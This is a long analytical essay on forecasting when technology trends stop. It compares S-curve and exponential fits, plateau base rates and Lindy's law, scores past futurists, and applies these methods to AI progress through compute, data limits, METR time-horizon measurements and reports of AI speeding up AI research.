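Some ceilings are easy to find. The share of households with a refrigerator can't exceed 100%, and a disease can't infect more people than exist. For an epidemic, the way the disease spreads gives a lower ceiling. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, growth stops in a simple model once the share of people infected reaches 1 − 1/R₀. That is two-thirds of the population if R₀ is 3 and one-third if it is 1.5. R₀ may be almost that uncertain early in an epidemic, when a forecast is most valuable. Sandberg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once the growing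 quantity passes a third of its ceiling, but a forecaster needs a good estimate of the ceiling to apply that rule.

Knowing the mechanism can help even when it does not supply L directly. In the simulation, supplying k brought the average estimate closer to the truth. If there is reason to think the slowdown will mirror the earlier growth, data up to the inflection point are enough to estimate L. An engineer who knows why a trend holds can also look for a limit that has not yet affected it, as Gelsinger did when he calculated the power that future processors would need.

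Growth can stop well before it reaches a physical limit, however. Aircraft stopped getting faster far below theirs because nobody would pay for more speed. A forecaster who had correctly calculated that limit and fitted an S-curve to it would have expected decades of further progress. Modis sets a stricter condition, under which an S-curve applies only when something able to multiply is competing for a limited resource. Phones spreading through a population meet that condition reasonably well. The limited resource is much less clear for a measure of performance, such as calculations per second or the difficulty of the problems a machine can solve.

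### Confident exponentials and confident S-curves

Evidence that S-curves forecast badly also counts against extending an exponential trend, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinite ceiling. People who extend exponentials sometimes wrongly take comfort from the failures of S-curves. In the table, the first 15 years fit the exponential about as well as they fit a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 or 10,000. Anyone who extends the exponential to year 30 is assuming a very high ceiling, just as someone who draws the first curve is assuming a low one.

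An S-curve has the right shape in the long run, since no real quantity grows exponentially forever, but it is little use for forecasting if it puts the slowdown in the wrong place. If a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling and the fitted curve puts it at half, the forecast ceiling is too low by a factor of 50. An exponential curve would be closer to the truth for years.

The choice of curve hardly matters for a short forecast, because all three curves in the table predict growth of between 33% and 41% in year 16. A long forecast needs a range of ceilings, which the record can't supply. Wagenvoort instead uses the growth of 120 past technologies to set the plausible shapes before looking at the technology to be forecast. In hindcasts, the resulting ranges contained the outcomes about as often as they should. However, the sample includes only technologies with a complete S-curve, which leaves out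 those that were still growing strongly, and it records adoption rather than performance.

His median forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Even with decades of good data, his 90% range runs from 13 to 470 petawatt-hours, a 36-fold difference.

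## How often do trends stop, and who has predicted the stop?

A forecaster who can't find a trend's ceiling in its own record can estimate a base rate by counting how often comparable trends have stopped. The research group AI Impacts has made two collections that might supply this rate, one of trends that stalled and one of trends that jumped upwards.

### Eleven records with plateaus

Jeffrey Heninger's *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines graphs of eleven performance records, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the efficiency of steam power plants, land speed, the height of structures and the energy of particle accelerators. Heninger found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, when a record improved little or not at all, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21. Overall, these technologies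 spent nearly as long on plateaus as they did improving.

The record for the brightest artificial light is the most dramatic case of a trend stopping. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity*, scientists on the Manhattan Project set a record in 1943 by exploding a charge inside argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 degrees. That record stood for 17 years, until the laser. Between 1960 and 1976, lasers raised the record by a factor of ten billion, doubling it about every six months. The record then stayed the same for 19 years. Extending the laser trend from 1976 to 1995 would have given a figure nearly a trillion times too high.

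One obstacle was that very intense pulses damaged the equipment that amplified them. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou published a way round this, which was to stretch a pulse out, amplify it and then compress it again. The record in Heninger's data did not move for another decade. Averages hide all of this. Over the 65 years from 1943, intensity grew by about 90% a year, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, even though the record stood still for 36 of them. (The page on light intensity puts the growth at 190%, probably because someone misread a yearly growth factor of 1.9.)

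Bridge spans are a milder case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists the main span of New York's George Washington Bridge, opened in 1931, at 3,501 feet and the Golden Gate Bridge's, opened in 1937, at 4,200 feet. The Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge beat that by only 60 feet in 1964, and Heninger counts a 45-year plateau from 1937. Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge raised the record to 6,532 feet in 1998. Nobody built a longer span in the remaining 22 years of the series, but Heninger does not count those years as a second plateau.

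That inconsistency arises because he looked for visible changes in the graphs and did no statistical analysis. Two of the 18 plateaus are periods when accelerator energy kept rising, but more slowly. At least three others were still going when the data ended, so the true average length is probably above 21 years. The series on structures begins in 1950 because earlier data points are sparse, so it leaves out the longest plateau. By Grace's account, nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly 4,000 years.

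The plateaus are not independent of each other either. Eight of the 18 began between 1933 and 1943, and Heninger notes that the Second World War moved research effort elsewhere. If the war interrupted several trends, those plateaus are closer to one event than to several. Other causes he suggests are physical limits, regulation and changes in price (cheap fuel gives a farmer less reason to buy an efficient tractor). Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied some of the data, argued that engineers refine one basic design until they reach its best version, and progress then stalls until there is a new design. The move from argon flashes to lasers fits that description well.

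The 23 periods add up to about 460 years of progress and 18 plateaus, or one plateau for every 26 years of progress. If that rate were constant, an improving technology would have about a 4% chance of stalling in any year and about a one-in-three chance of stalling within ten years. But Heninger was collecting examples of progress stopping, so his records probably contain more stops than a typical set would.

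### Jumps in the other direction

Progress can also jump above the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures such a jump by how many years early it arrived. If a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, it would normally take 100 years to reach 800. If someone reaches 800 after only five years, the jump arrived 95 years early.

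The group found ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. These events affected 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. (Grace gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.)

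Like the count of plateaus, the 32% is not a base rate, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and had still not finished with about fifty of them. The group calls its figure a loose upper bound and says it never tried to estimate how often jumps occur in trends in general.

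Jumps matter for the study of stops because a trend's growth rate often changes when it jumps. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 a change coincided with a jump, though she warns that this was a quick check. Faster growth after a jump may not last. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the record was rising by 1.8 mph a year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 mph a year after. The next plateau Heninger identifies in land speed began in 1970 and lasted 27 years.

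A single event can be both a jump and a stop. In the nineteenth century, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships grew along a hyperbola, like Stine's speed curve, that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, sailed about a decade before that date and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The *Great Eastern* is among AI Impacts' ten jumps, but the plateau that followed is not among Heninger's 18.

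### What a fair sample would need

To find a true base rate, researchers would have to choose metrics before looking at the curves, for example by drawing them at random from a catalogue of engineering records. They would also need a fixed definition of a stop, such as five years of growth at less than a quarter of the previous decade's rate. Different researchers would then agree on whether the 22 quiet years for bridges count as a stop.

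They would then divide the number of stops by the total years of progress, including years from trends that are still running. Leaving those years out would make trends look shorter-lived than they are, just as studying only people who have died would understate how long people live. They would also have to account for stops that share a cause, such as a war, because those stops are not independent. Farmer and Lafond's 66 cost records would be a reasonable place to start, since the records were chosen mainly by whether data existed. But many of them are short, and a stall in cost may not behave like a stall in performance.

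Even a fair average of past trends might be a poor guide to one technology. Tractors and lasers have little in common except a rising trend, so a forecaster still has to decide which past trends resemble the one being forecast.

### Lindy's law

Some forecasters avoid choosing comparable cases by relying on the age of the trend alone. Lindy's law is the rule that something of unknown workings is expected to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it is t years old, then:

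chance of ending within x more years = x/(t + x)

The argument assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the thing's life, so the chance of arriving in the last tenth of that life is a tenth. Something t years old will end within x years only if the observer arrived in the last x/(t + x) of its life. The chance of that is x/(t + x), which is the formula.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of this in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account of having the idea at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its life, and so a 50% chance it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

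In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied the law to AI. He thinks people should understand the process behind a trend if they can, and offers the law as a default for those who regard AI progress as a complete mystery. Many people date the current era of AI to 2019, which made it seven years old. The chance that it will end within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. He says the era should last another seven years "on average", but that figure is the median. The average is infinite, because the formula assigns so much probability to very long durations.

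Alexander admits that 2019 is an arbitrary starting date, and the answer depends heavily on it. One could as easily start in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-labelling contest.

| Assumed start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of ending within 5 years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% | 2 years |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% | 7 years |
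| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 26% | 14 years |
| 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 7% | 70 years |

Someone who dates the trend from 1956, when AI became a field of research, can be almost sure that progress will continue, while someone who sees a new trend beginning in 2024 should expect it to end soon. The law gives no way to choose between these starting dates. Its 95% range for the time remaining is also very wide, from 1/39 of the trend's present age to 39 times that age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about two months to 273 years.

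### Objections to reasoning from age alone

The physicist Carlton Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he found six dogs over ten years old among his department's pets. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would die sooner, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 if his rule were right. Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died before reaching twice their 1999 ages.

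Caves accepts that the rule holds for a large group of dogs picked without regard to age, since about half of them will be in the first half of their lives. But that says nothing about a particular dog that is known to be 12. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things usually last:

chance of lasting x more years = Π(t + x)/Π(t)

Here Π(t) is the share of comparable things that reach age t. This agrees with Lindy's law only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, so that something twice as old is half as likely to end in the coming year. Dogs, by contrast, become more likely to die as they age. A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on its age. A technological trend could resemble any of these. Its survival might mean that engineers are good at removing obstacles, or that the trend is near its ceiling.

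In *Against the Copernicans*, Brian Weatherson (2007) found a contradiction in the rule. He imagines two plays, one that has run for 60 weeks and another that has run for seven. The rule gives the newer play a 50% chance of lasting another seven weeks. But the plays have also been running together for seven weeks, so the rule gives a 50% chance that both will still be running in another seven. Both figures can be right only if the older play is certain to survive whenever the newer one does, which is absurd.

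One reader replied that the rule may apply to each play separately but not to the pair. That reading avoids the contradiction but makes the rule hard to use on AI, because "AI progress" also combines several things, including chips, data and algorithms. A forecaster would have to apply the rule either to the combination or to its parts, and the rule includes no basis for choosing between them.

In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000), Gott told the New York Times that his formula may be the best estimate available when prior information is weak. He also tested it on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, and reported that 94.55% of them left office within his 95% range, with one case still undecided. The match is close, but the test used a large group picked without regard to age, and Caves never disputed that the formula works for such groups.

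The two sides disagree less than their argument suggests. Monton and Kierland (2006), in *How to predict future duration from present age*, find problems in the details of Gott's reasoning but defend its core, that in many circumstances an older process is likely to last longer. Even Caves calls the rule the best bet when a forecaster can identify no relevant time scale. That condition seldom holds for a technology, because budgets, factories and physical limits suggest time scales. For comparison, the constant rate in Heninger's data gives an 8% chance of a stall within two years, whatever the trend's age.

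### Predicting the end too early

Alexander's post also collects cases where people predicted a slowdown too early. His main example is an S-curve that researchers fitted to AI progress in early 2026, but forecasters in other fields have made the same mistake.

The International Energy Agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly showed annual solar installations levelling off or even falling. Instead, they rose from about 75 gigawatts in 2016 to about 600 in 2024. The agency has said that its main scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. That is a fair description, but governments kept adding policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so anyone who planned by the scenarios underestimated solar growth every year.

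The United Nations made a similar error about birth rates. For many countries, it projected that the decline was about to level off, but the decline continued. Its method assumes that very low birth rates tend to recover, as some did in Europe in the 2000s. Alexander notes that South Korea's rate may have flattened, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

Oil is a more mixed case. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970, at 9.6 million barrels a day. By 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Then fracking reversed the decline, and by 2024 production was above 13 million. Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate. He expected a peak of about 12.5 billion barrels a year around 2000, but by then the world was producing about twice that and output was still growing.

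In 1998 Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that conventional oil production would begin to decline within about ten years. They may have been right about conventional oil, since the International Energy Agency later judged that conventional crude had peaked in 2006. But total production kept rising because companies turned to other sources, so the forecast failed as a guide to whether there would be enough fuel. Similarly, the stall in clock speed mattered little to people who could use parallel chips.

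People have announced the end of Moore's law for decades. Engineers once widely expected that printing circuits with light would fail at features of about one micron, but by the mid-2000s factories were using light to print features less than a tenth of that size. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead. Within a week Gelsinger, by then the head of Intel, said it was alive and well. Both men were selling chips, and both had some evidence. Gelsinger could point out that transistors were still getting denser, and Huang that this was happening more slowly than before and that the cost per transistor had nearly stopped falling.

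### Counting the correct predictions too

Like the five failed trends, these stories are famous for their misses. A full record would also include people who correctly predicted a slowdown, people who correctly predicted continued growth, and people who predicted growth just before it ended. Stine and Intel's clock-speed forecasters belong to the last group, and Gordon Moore belongs to the first. When Moore lengthened his doubling time in 1975, he was roughly right about how much growth would slow, and he gave the reason in advance: designers were running out of clever ways to save space.

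Even a full record of predictions would need careful scoring. Suppose a trend lasts exactly 25 years, and at the start of each year a pessimist predicts that it will end within two years while an optimist predicts that it won't. The pessimist is wrong 23 times and the optimist only twice, even though the optimist never warned that the trend would end.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Zero is perfect. The pessimist scores 0.92 and the optimist 0.08. A forecaster who gives the correct average chance of 8% every year scores 0.074, hardly better than the optimist. So a good score on a long-lived trend is weak evidence of foresight. Forecasters show skill at predicting stops only if they raise their probability before stops and keep it low at other times.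 Testing whether anyone can do this would require dated probabilities for many trends, which the famous announcements seldom included.

### How well futurists have done

Some general technology forecasts have been scored for accuracy. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, including home computers, long periods of human hibernation, and chemical methods for improving memory and learning. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had a panel judge the forecasts, and it rated fewer than half of them correct. The panel rated about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but no more than half in any other field.

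Albright attributed the difference to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronic components. Kahn and Wiener could extend a computing trend that continued for the rest of the century, but they had no such trend to follow in most other fields. This is some evidence for trusting exponential trends, but it comes from one list and one unusually durable trend.

A forecaster's score also depends on who grades the predictions. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and they rated only about half of them true or mostly true. Volunteers gave that rating to about a quarter of his predictions for 2019.

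Dan Luu (2022) was stricter still in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, where he scored predictions that were specific enough to check. He rated about 7% of Kurzweil's as correct, 3% of the physicist Michio Kaku's and 10% of the futurist Patrick Dixon's. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, but he makes his predictions as public bets and often bets against dramatic change, which is an easier way to be right. Most of the predictions Luu scored are about new inventions, not the end of a trend. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, is a partial exception. Luu found most of his predictions too vague to score, but noticed that Toffler often declared a trend important and lasting just as it was about to stop.

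Carie Mullins used a more mechanical rule in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting* (2012), a study of nearly a thousand forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast passed if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the years it looked ahead, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About two in five forecasts looking up to ten years ahead passed, compared with about one in seven of those looking further. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gives them a larger margin, such as six years either way for a 20-year forecast.

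In a further analysis published in 2013, Mullins and three colleagues found that forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about timing, while experts were better at naming things that eventually happened. Events came later than forecast about as often as they came earlier, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have improved them.

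## How fast is AI improving, and what could slow it?

In Mullins's study, forecasts that extended a trend were the most accurate about timing, and AI has several trends to extend. Some measure inputs, mainly computing, better algorithms and data, while others measure what the finished models can do. These need separate treatment because, as Bloom and his colleagues showed, output can grow steadily for decades while relying on growth in an input that can't be sustained.

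### Compute, algorithms and data

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest input to count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips explain only a little of this growth, since Epoch estimates that a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. To sustain fivefold growth, developers must therefore spend nearly four times as much each year, unless they train for longer or use less precise arithmetic.

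Better algorithms reach the same result with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Some later estimates are higher. Forecasters often multiply the algorithmic gain by the growth in compute itself, which gives about 15-fold growth a year in "effective compute".

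Multiplying the gains from compute and algorithms treats them as independent, which they aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested some of the key innovations at small scale and could account for only a small part of the measured gain. Most of the gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, some of the algorithmic progress would stop too.

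Data is the input with the most obvious limit. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that the usable stock of public text written by humans is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but could be from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

A tenfold uncertainty about the stock of text changes the date when it would run out by only three years. In a standard training run, the best amount of text to train on grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year. If training sets grow at that rate from the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026, 300 trillion around the start of 2028 and 1,000 trillion in 2029.

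Developers have two ways around the shortage of human-written text. One is to train on synthetic data, which is text written by models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse, though other experiments found little harm when synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires problems with checkable answers, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most other work.

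Reinforcement learning produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. As an early measure of their effect, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025, largely without bigger training runs.

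### Power, chips and money

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch estimated how large a training run various limits would allow by 2030, relative to GPT-4's. The last column below is calculated by projecting fivefold growth a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Limit | Largest possible run, compared with GPT-4 | When fivefold growth gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | late 2028 |
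| Chip production | 50,000 times | late 2029 |
| Data, including images and synthetic text | 80,000 times | early 2030 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 1,000,000 times | late 2031 |

Each estimate could be off by a factor of ten or more. But with growth this fast, the limits would arrive close together, and a developer who completely solved the power problem would gain about a year before running short of chips.

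Money may run out before any of these. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost $80 billion five years later and about $6 trillion ten years later, a fifth of what the US economy now produces in a year. Investors will pay for each larger run only if they expect the resulting model to earn back its cost.

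### What the models can do

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, produced the best-known measure of AI ability. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over the same ones. For each model it then fits this formula:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, σ(x) is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one-half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. In the original 2025 study, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

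Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists how far it had risen by early 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that they grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before, so they now double in under four months instead of nearly eight.

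The recent rate of improvement is less certain than it looks, because METR was running out of hard tasks. To put an upper bound on a model's ability, it needs tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and Lee notes that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon had doubled about every five months since o1 if the true figure was 5 hours, or every two months if it was 66. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours".

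On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

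The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. A point has no natural meaning, but the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, close to METR's own recent figure.

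Critics question what a time horizon means more than how fast it is growing. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are contrived because a program can score them all, mistakes rarely have consequences, and no task involves working with anyone else. He also thinks the people timed for the human baseline were too few and unrepresentative. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% success a low bar.

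A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58 in METR's formula. If the formula held at 95% success, the model's horizon at that rate would be about two minutes.

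Two re-analyses tested METR's statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be biased, because METR may have given the harder tasks to better programmers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) used the same public data and found that doubling a task's length does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, so a straight line on METR's chart needn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily.

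### Has the curve already turned?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models, the last from November 2025, and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found an inflection point far in the future.

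The two fits differ partly in how they count errors. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Ge and his co-authors minimise the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon therefore adds 256 to the total, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 instead of four minutes adds only 16. As a result, a handful of models from 2025 determine the shape of the curve. The fit is also prone to the usual bias towards an inflection point near the present.

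The paper's other argument doesn't depend on that fit. It splits a model's horizon into two parts:

h = γ₁ × B(d) × (1 + γ₂ × R(d))

B is the ability of the base model released on date d, R is what reasoning adds (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each part follows its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues' fit of this version placed the base model's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and reasoning's at 6 June 2026. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning began improving rapidly just as base models were levelling out.

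The first date fits what people in the industry were saying. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reports that in November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains, and many articles declared that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that beat previous records on several of the hardest benchmarks, often by ten percentage points or more.

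Ge and his co-authors also prove a theorem about multiplying S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The product of three such curves first grows at three times the rate of a single curve. Growth slows to twice the single-curve rate when the first curve levels out, then to the single-curve rate, and then stops. The theorem shows how growth can remain strong even as the curves behind it level out. But it also implies that growth should slow at each stage, whereas growth in METR's record sped up after 2024. The fitted version avoids this problem by having the contribution from reasoning begin suddenly with o1.

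Their comparison of fits is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. The simple S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The two-part model has an error of 204 if both parts are S-curves and 2,875 if both are exponentials. With γ₂ close to zero, the version with two exponentials can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly, so it should never fit much worse. Its error is about eight times as high because they fitted it to task successes but measured the error on horizons.

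Later models have scored above the ceiling of the simple S-curve. At the curve's inflection point in mid-2025, the best models had horizons of between one and a half and two hours, so its ceiling is twice that, or three to four hours. Opus 4.5, which came out within days of the last model in the data, scored nearly five hours. That result alone was weak evidence against the curve, because METR's interval ran from under two hours to over 20. Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, but METR had changed its task set by then, which raised GPT-5's score from a little over two hours to more than three. Raising the ceiling to match gives about five hours, which is at the very bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Astral Codex Ten used this fit as its main example of a slowdown predicted too early.

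The argument made by Ge and his co-authors is still defensible. They said that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make one. Their two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the 12-hour score was above both curves. By July METR's old tasks were too easy to measure the best models, so a fair test has to use the longer ones. Their plateau is also difficult to refute because it assumes no further breakthrough as big as reasoning. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted the paper in 2026 as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and the abstract still says that the inflection point has passed.

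Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each one to the early part of a record, measured the error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method, called hindcasting, prevents a curve from ranking first just because it has more adjustable parameters. The test covered four measures: Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

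Progress on three of the four measures had sped up. Two straight lines predicted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. This may be because it allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't aimed at, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that the other three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up.

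None of Epoch's eight curves levels off. The test could detect a change to a slower line, but it didn't include an S-curve, so it doesn't directly answer Ge and his co-authors. Both papers report that reasoning gave progress a second push in late 2024. A pair of straight lines describes a single change of pace and gives no reason to expect the pace to keep rising or to fall.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

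The pace could keep rising if AI does more of the research, as Good expected in 1959. The most direct evidence comes from METR's report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published on 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's own version of Epoch's index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

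METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It estimates the overall speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times and credits about 80% of it to AI, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) People still ran the research and used AI mostly as an assistant.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most convincing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, according to a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies,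 but they give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones reports that critics doubt whether a group that depends on a company's cooperation can act as a check on that company.

There are other explanations for the speed-up. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain a large part. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, not a lasting change of pace, but he thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule that out.

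Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those using its most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are poor judges of this, but even if the figure were right, a company could still be moving only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain on half of the work speeds up the whole by a factor of only 1.8, because the other half, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before.

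OpenAI has released more detailed figures, which are also self-reported. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents complete on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

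Naam argues that such data rebut METR's chart. He calculates that AI can complete real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success, while extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons more than 30 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

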